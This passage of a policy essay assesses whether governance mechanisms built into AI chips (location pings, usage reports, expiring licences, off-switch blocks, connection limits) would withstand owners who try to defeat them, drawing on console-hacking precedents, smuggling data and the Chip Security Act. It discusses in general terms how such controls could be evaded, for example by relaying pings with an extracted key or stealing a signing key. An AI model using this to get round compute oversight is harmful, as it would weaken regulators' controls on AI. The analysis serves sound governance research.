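Carlini and colleagues expect defences to weaken if they only make an attack tedious, but to remain useful if they impose hard barriers. Linux's layered defences kept the model from exploiting it remotely, even after several thousand scans. Physical delays should hold up better than tedious programming. An AI agent could run a glitching rig all night, but if one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, it still has to wait for the console to restart each time. Gaasedelen also had to develop new hardware tools to observe the Xbox One, according to an article that Schneier quotes.

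Updates can also help attackers. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, point out that a patch helps attackers find the flaw it repairs. Carlini and colleagues gave their model a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 as promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. Most computer owners can protect themselves by updating quickly, but someone who wants to unlock a device can refuse the update and have a model study the patch, so each repair may make older firmware easier to break.

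Safeguards on commercial models may keep some of these abilities from ordinary attackers for a while. But anyone can download open-weight models and run them without such safeguards. AISI found that these models lagged the leading models by 6 to 10 months on security tasks in 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed. It cautioned that open-weight models might not match the leading models' more recent jumps in ability.

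### Testing a device before selling it

Manufacturers can use the same models, and they already have the source code and circuit design, while an attacker may have to extract the boot ROM before reading it. The Xbox One's boot ROM was only about 19 kilobytes. Spending $20,000, or even $2 million, to search such a small program for flaws would add little to the price of a product that sells in the millions.

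Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run. They compare AI models to fuzzers, programs that feed random data to software until it crashes. Despite early fears that they would mainly help attackers, fuzzers became a standard tool for finding flaws before release. Anthropic initially gave its model to selected companies and open-source developers for the same purpose. But repairs were much slower than discovery. When the paper appeared in April 2026, developers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws the model had found.

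On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* described a flaw that an internal Anthropic model had helped find in EDK II, an open-source project that underpins the firmware of most servers. Google's AI found the flaw independently, and an attacker could use it to bypass secure boot, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). Since two companies found it, it is more plausible that somebody else had too. Developers have written a fix, but Anthropic expects it to take months to reach machines in use.

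A flaw in a boot ROM cannot be patched, even late. The iPhone flaw of June 2026 affects chips that were still running Apple's latest software, according to TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years targets chips* (2026). Better tools would have helped Apple only before it made those chips.

Testing would also have to be extremely thorough. Suppose a boot ROM contains five exploitable mistakes and a review has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all five is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so about two in five such products would still go on sale with a permanent flaw. Repeated reviews should improve those odds, but the maker has to stop when production begins. Attackers can keep searching the same code with newer AI models for as long as the device is worth unlocking. A perfect code review would not have protected the Xbox One, which was compromised even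 though its boot ROM apparently contained no bugs.

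## Which precedents apply to AI accelerators

The pessimistic argument about rules built into AI chips goes roughly like this:

1. Attackers have broken nearly every restriction in hardware that they held.
2. They could do so because they held the hardware.
3. The people who want to escape the rules would hold the AI chips.
4. They will therefore remove the restrictions soon enough to defeat their purpose.

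Rohlf's comparison of the proposals with DRM comes close to this. Attackers have publicly broken 20 of the 22 restrictions in the previous section's table, all but DirecTV's P4 card and the nuclear code locks, so someone may well demonstrate a break of a governed AI chip eventually. But unlocking one chip achieves very little, and 13 years after the Xbox One's launch, nobody has yet packaged the attack on it for others to use.

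### Possession, design and time

Physical possession of a device gives an attacker more methods to try, but the design largely determines how long they take. Owners of the first Xbox and the Xbox One could open, probe and restart their consoles equally freely, yet the first Xbox lasted six months and the Xbox One's boot ROM lasted 148 months. Some attackers hardly touched the device. Farmers used copies of a dealers' program, and miners changed their own software. Possession mattered most in the attacks on server enclaves, where someone had to fit a circuit board next to the processor.

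Whether opponents would hold the chips depends on who buys them. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale from CNAS. In a minimally adversarial setting, owners spend little on attacks and badly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend a lot but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they don't care whether they are discovered.

A cloud company in Malaysia that hopes to buy next year's chips probably has little incentive to break the restrictions on the ones it has. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes an American supplier who says its customers there would readily promise to install Nvidia's tracking tool if that got them approved. A military laboratory with smuggled chips has a strong incentive to break the restrictions. The iPhone, which CNAS cites as a success, may therefore be a fair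 precedent for the cloud company but a poor one for the laboratory.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim about time. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that AI accelerators last around three years. Suppose a manufacturer sells a chip at a steady rate for two years, each chip works for three years, and at some point someone publishes an easy break that no update can fix. If the break comes 13 months after sales begin, as with the Switch's boot ROM, 90 per cent of the chips' total working time remains. If it comes after 38 months, as with the PlayStation 3's hypervisor, 28 per cent remains. If it comes after 69 months, as with the Xbox 360's start-up hash check, every chip is already out of use.

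This could be too optimistic because manufacturers sometimes carry a flaw from one generation to the next, as Apple did with every iPhone chip from the A5 to the A11. Buyers who cannot easily get new chips may also keep old ones longer. With a working life of five years, 8 per cent of the chips' working time would remain after 69 months. Still, an attacker has to succeed early, and the early breaks mostly came from software flaws and badly kept secrets, which designers know how to reduce.

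### Advantages that console makers lacked

Console makers had tens of millions of customers. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023, according to an estimate by Lennart Heim and a co-author that O'Gara and colleagues cite. The largest clusters are also hard to hide because they use so much power. A hundred thousand H100s, at about 700 watts each, draw about 70 megawatts before cooling. Ansari considers power monitoring ready for detecting large clusters, but it cannot distinguish AI training from other workloads such as climate simulation, and nobody has published its rate of false alarms.

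Heim, who studies how governments could regulate AI through computing power, has favoured evidence that does not depend on locked hardware. Ansari quotes Heim and colleagues as calling it "highly feasible" to use records that cloud companies already keep for billing. Heim also contributed to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. The paper lists anti-tamper hardware and the verification of chip locations among unsolved problems, though its many co-authors did not necessarily endorse every part.

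Nobody could inspect the devices in millions of homes, but an inspector can open a sample of servers. If an operator had tampered with 1 per cent of its machines, checking 300 at random would find at least one altered machine 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), provided the tampering was visible. Ansari therefore argues that the standard for chips should be tamper evidence, as in international nuclear inspections, rather than absolute tamper-proofing.

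Buyers also depend on the manufacturer for their next chips, which gives it leverage over them unless they buy from smugglers. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a press report that Nvidia now asks cloud companies for lists of their customers before allocating chips to them. DirecTV had similar leverage over subscribers who wanted next week's programmes.

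An attacker would also have to alter thousands of chips without ruining them, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design that makes this harder. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each doing a minor but essential job, such as routing data. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero. The block generates a random number, and the licensor signs a licence for that number, which adds to the allowance. Each operation uses part of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left. Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

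Suppose an attacker could disable a block without damaging the chip 99.9 per cent of the time. If each chip had 1,000 blocks, 37 per cent of chips would survive the attack on all of them. With 10,000 blocks, about one chip in 22,000 would survive. An attacker normally needs to succeed only once, but Petrie hopes to make it necessary to succeed against every block. The calculation assumes that each block takes separate work to disable. If all the blocks shared a design, a mistake in it could let an attacker disable them together, so Petrie suggests mixing several independent designs on one chip.

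An earlier proposal by Petrie and others, flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), uses a single extra processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. Ansari thinks the enclosure would be easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but calls the processor a single point of failure. The closest precedent is the IBM 4758, a bank security module from which keys could be extracted through its software without defeating its hardware. But bank modules produce little heat, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that its enclosure would have to release the heat without creating an opening for attackers.

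### Advantages that console hackers lacked

At $30,000 each, 10,000 unlocked chips are worth $300 million. By the incentive model in the previous section, a $50 million research effort would pay for itself as long as unlocking each chip cost less than $25,000, which would cover a great deal of skilled labour. O'Gara and colleagues mention 2023 reports of assembly lines that rebuilt gaming graphics cards for AI work in data centres. Those workers did not have to defeat a lock, but their work shows that reworking cards on an industrial scale is realistic.

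Petrie designs mainly against a secret, privately run project with a $1 billion budget, and considers a state harder to defend against. Spending $1 billion to unlock 10,000 chips would cost $100,000 per chip, more than three times the price of a chip. Such a project makes sense only if it unlocks far more chips or its backers cannot get unrestricted ones.

A state laboratory has no need to fear the copyright laws that closed 321 Studios and sent Gary Bowser to prison, and it has no reason to publish the flaws it finds. Sony repaired the PlayStation 3's USB flaw within weeks because PSJailbreak was sold openly. If a government broke an AI chip secretly, the manufacturer would not know there was a flaw to fix, and the break could stay useful until the chips wore out. It might also work on the next generation of chips if the designers reused the same circuit.

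Stealing the licensor's signing key could be easier than any of this. With that key, an attacker could issue unlimited licences that all of Petrie's thousands of blocks would accept. Petrie wants to build the matching public key permanently into the circuit so that owners cannot replace it, but then the licensor cannot replace it either. Sony had the same problem with keys fixed in consoles it had already sold. Petrie's remedies are to use different keys for different batches of chips and to require several independent parties to sign.

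Requiring several signers would also make coercion harder. A government could order a company on its territory to sign licences, but it would have less power over signers in other countries. But the signers could refuse to sign, or lose their keys. If every copy of the keys were lost, all the chips would stop working permanently.

### Smuggling instead of tampering

For now, a buyer in China has little reason to attack a chip's restrictions, because smugglers can supply unrestricted chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) gives one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into the country in 2024 and 2025, enough for one to two leading AI supercomputers. The figure is uncertain because it is extrapolated from detected smuggling.

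The trade is hard to police because a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces some chips to China through university purchases and through Southeast Asia. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares customs records for the same two years, in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a deal that moved more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

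A Chinese company can also rent chips that never leave a permitted country, and a location check would not detect this. The US Commerce Department closed part of this route in November 2026, when it began to require a licence for foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms.

New restrictions would take years to displace this supply. Ansari cites a CNAS estimate that full on-chip mechanisms would need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become widespread. Until then, a lack of attacks on the locked chips would be weak evidence that the locks were strong. The same doubt applies to the Xbox One's long record.

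### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

In a ping-based location check, a trusted server sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip seem farther away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore.

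The closest precedent for checking an AI chip's location by timing its replies is the locality check in HDCP 2, the encryption for video cables. That check failed because of a mistake in the protocol, although the timing principle was sound. The owner of an AI chip would be more likely to extract the chip's secret key, as researchers did with server processors in 2025, and copy it to a machine in the permitted country, which would then answer in the chip's place.

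Failing the check has different consequences, though. A player withholds the film if it detects a possible relay, but a late or missing reply to a regulator's server only gives the regulator a reason to investigate, and by then the chip may be out of reach. The check is mostly useful for finding the reseller before the next shipment. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces export controls, has very limited resources, so it may struggle to follow up many leads.

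In 2026, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared several ways of locating chips by whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Tavenner reports that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. GPS, video inspections and inventory software did not meet the security criterion. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The researchers still recommend inspections as a supplement.

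Pings also cannot show who is using a chip or reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking is not feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without knowing who controls the server. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from a think tank that supports the idea, finds that a software-only version would be feasible and fairly cheap. The critics are right that location alone reveals little, but a check that catches only chips in the wrong country would still be useful against the smuggling that Tavenner describes.

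The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of verification for exported AI chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed pings, on-site audits, certification by American companies that keep control of their chips, or other methods the Commerce Department approved. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version on 26 March 2026, by a vote of 42–0 according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

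Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main requirement of the committee's version of the bill. Within a year of enactment, exported chips would need a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether anyone has diverted them, as far as existing techniques make this practicable. A chip could meet this requirement to detect diversion without being able to switch itself off. Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, since an operator with notice could move the evidence. This is a good objection, and it would undermine the sampling calculation above.

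Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that the defence bill's text was still to come.

The industry has been less united than its public statements suggested. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could of course track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing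 in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying chips' locations. The tool already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia gave no starting date and did not explain what would happen to a company that refused. Only Nvidia's two newest chip families support the signed reports the tool relies on. The announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, but it gives little evidence of how well the tool would resist an owner determined to defeat it.

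### Usage reports

A usage report is a signed statement of how much or what kind of work a chip has done. Its closest precedents, server enclaves and Nvidia's confidential computing mode, are discouraging because researchers with physical access to the servers got false attestations past the checks for both.

A regulator could check such reports against other evidence, which Secret Network's users could not do. A company that reported idle chips would have to explain any high electricity use. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. A company could also run permitted work alongside forbidden work, which would account for some of the power. Usage reports would therefore be much more useful for finding large discrepancies than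 for proving that a company had stayed just below a limit.

### Licences that expire

Licences like those O'Gara and colleagues describe go back to a 2024 proposal by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. Kulp and colleagues point out that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and power. Ansari considers reusing these counters the weakest option against a determined owner, because Nvidia built them for debugging and the chip's firmware can access them.

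Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its server processors, but those customers mostly want a working relationship with Intel. DirecTV's cards are the better comparison for a hostile owner, since they too depended on regular messages from the company.

Compromised AI chips would cost far more to replace than DirecTV's cards did. DirecTV could also reach every card by satellite, but some AI companies want to keep their data centres disconnected from the internet for security, so someone would have to carry licences in by hand. Petrie suggests making each licence last for days, to allow for interruptions. Longer licences are more convenient, but they give a thief more time to use stolen chips before the licence expires.

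In August 2025 Nvidia stated that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The Polish trains that refused to start after independent servicing show how much a lock can harm a legitimate operator. An expiring licence is somewhat safer than a switch that responds to a secret command, since a hacker who wanted to stop the chips would have to block licence renewals for days, and the owner would notice. But the licensor could still cut off a customer for political reasons, which may worry foreign buyers more than hackers do.

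### Workload limits

If a rule against large training runs relied on the chip to detect training, it would closely resemble Nvidia's mining limiter and would probably work less well. Miners partly evaded the limiter's second version within three months, even though Ethereum mining was a single fixed calculation. AI training is harder to identify because developers constantly change their methods for ordinary reasons, and because running a finished model uses much of the same arithmetic. A limit strict enough to catch disguised training would also slow many customers who weren't breaking the rule.

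O'Gara and colleagues discuss a limit under which a chip could exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips, and slowly with everything else. Small jobs would run normally, but a company could not easily combine 100,000 chips for one training run. The chip would not need to recognize what it was running. This limit resembles the lack of double-precision circuits on Nvidia's gaming cards more than it resembles the mining limiter. No patch could restore those circuits, and an owner could not unlock fast connections if they were physically absent.

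Limits on connections are only partly comparable to missing circuits. Nobody could do fast double-precision arithmetic without the hardware, but developers are learning to train models across separate clusters with slower links between them, which an owner could do without having to break the chips' restrictions. O'Gara and colleagues expect this progress to weaken limits on connections more than it weakens licences or location checks.
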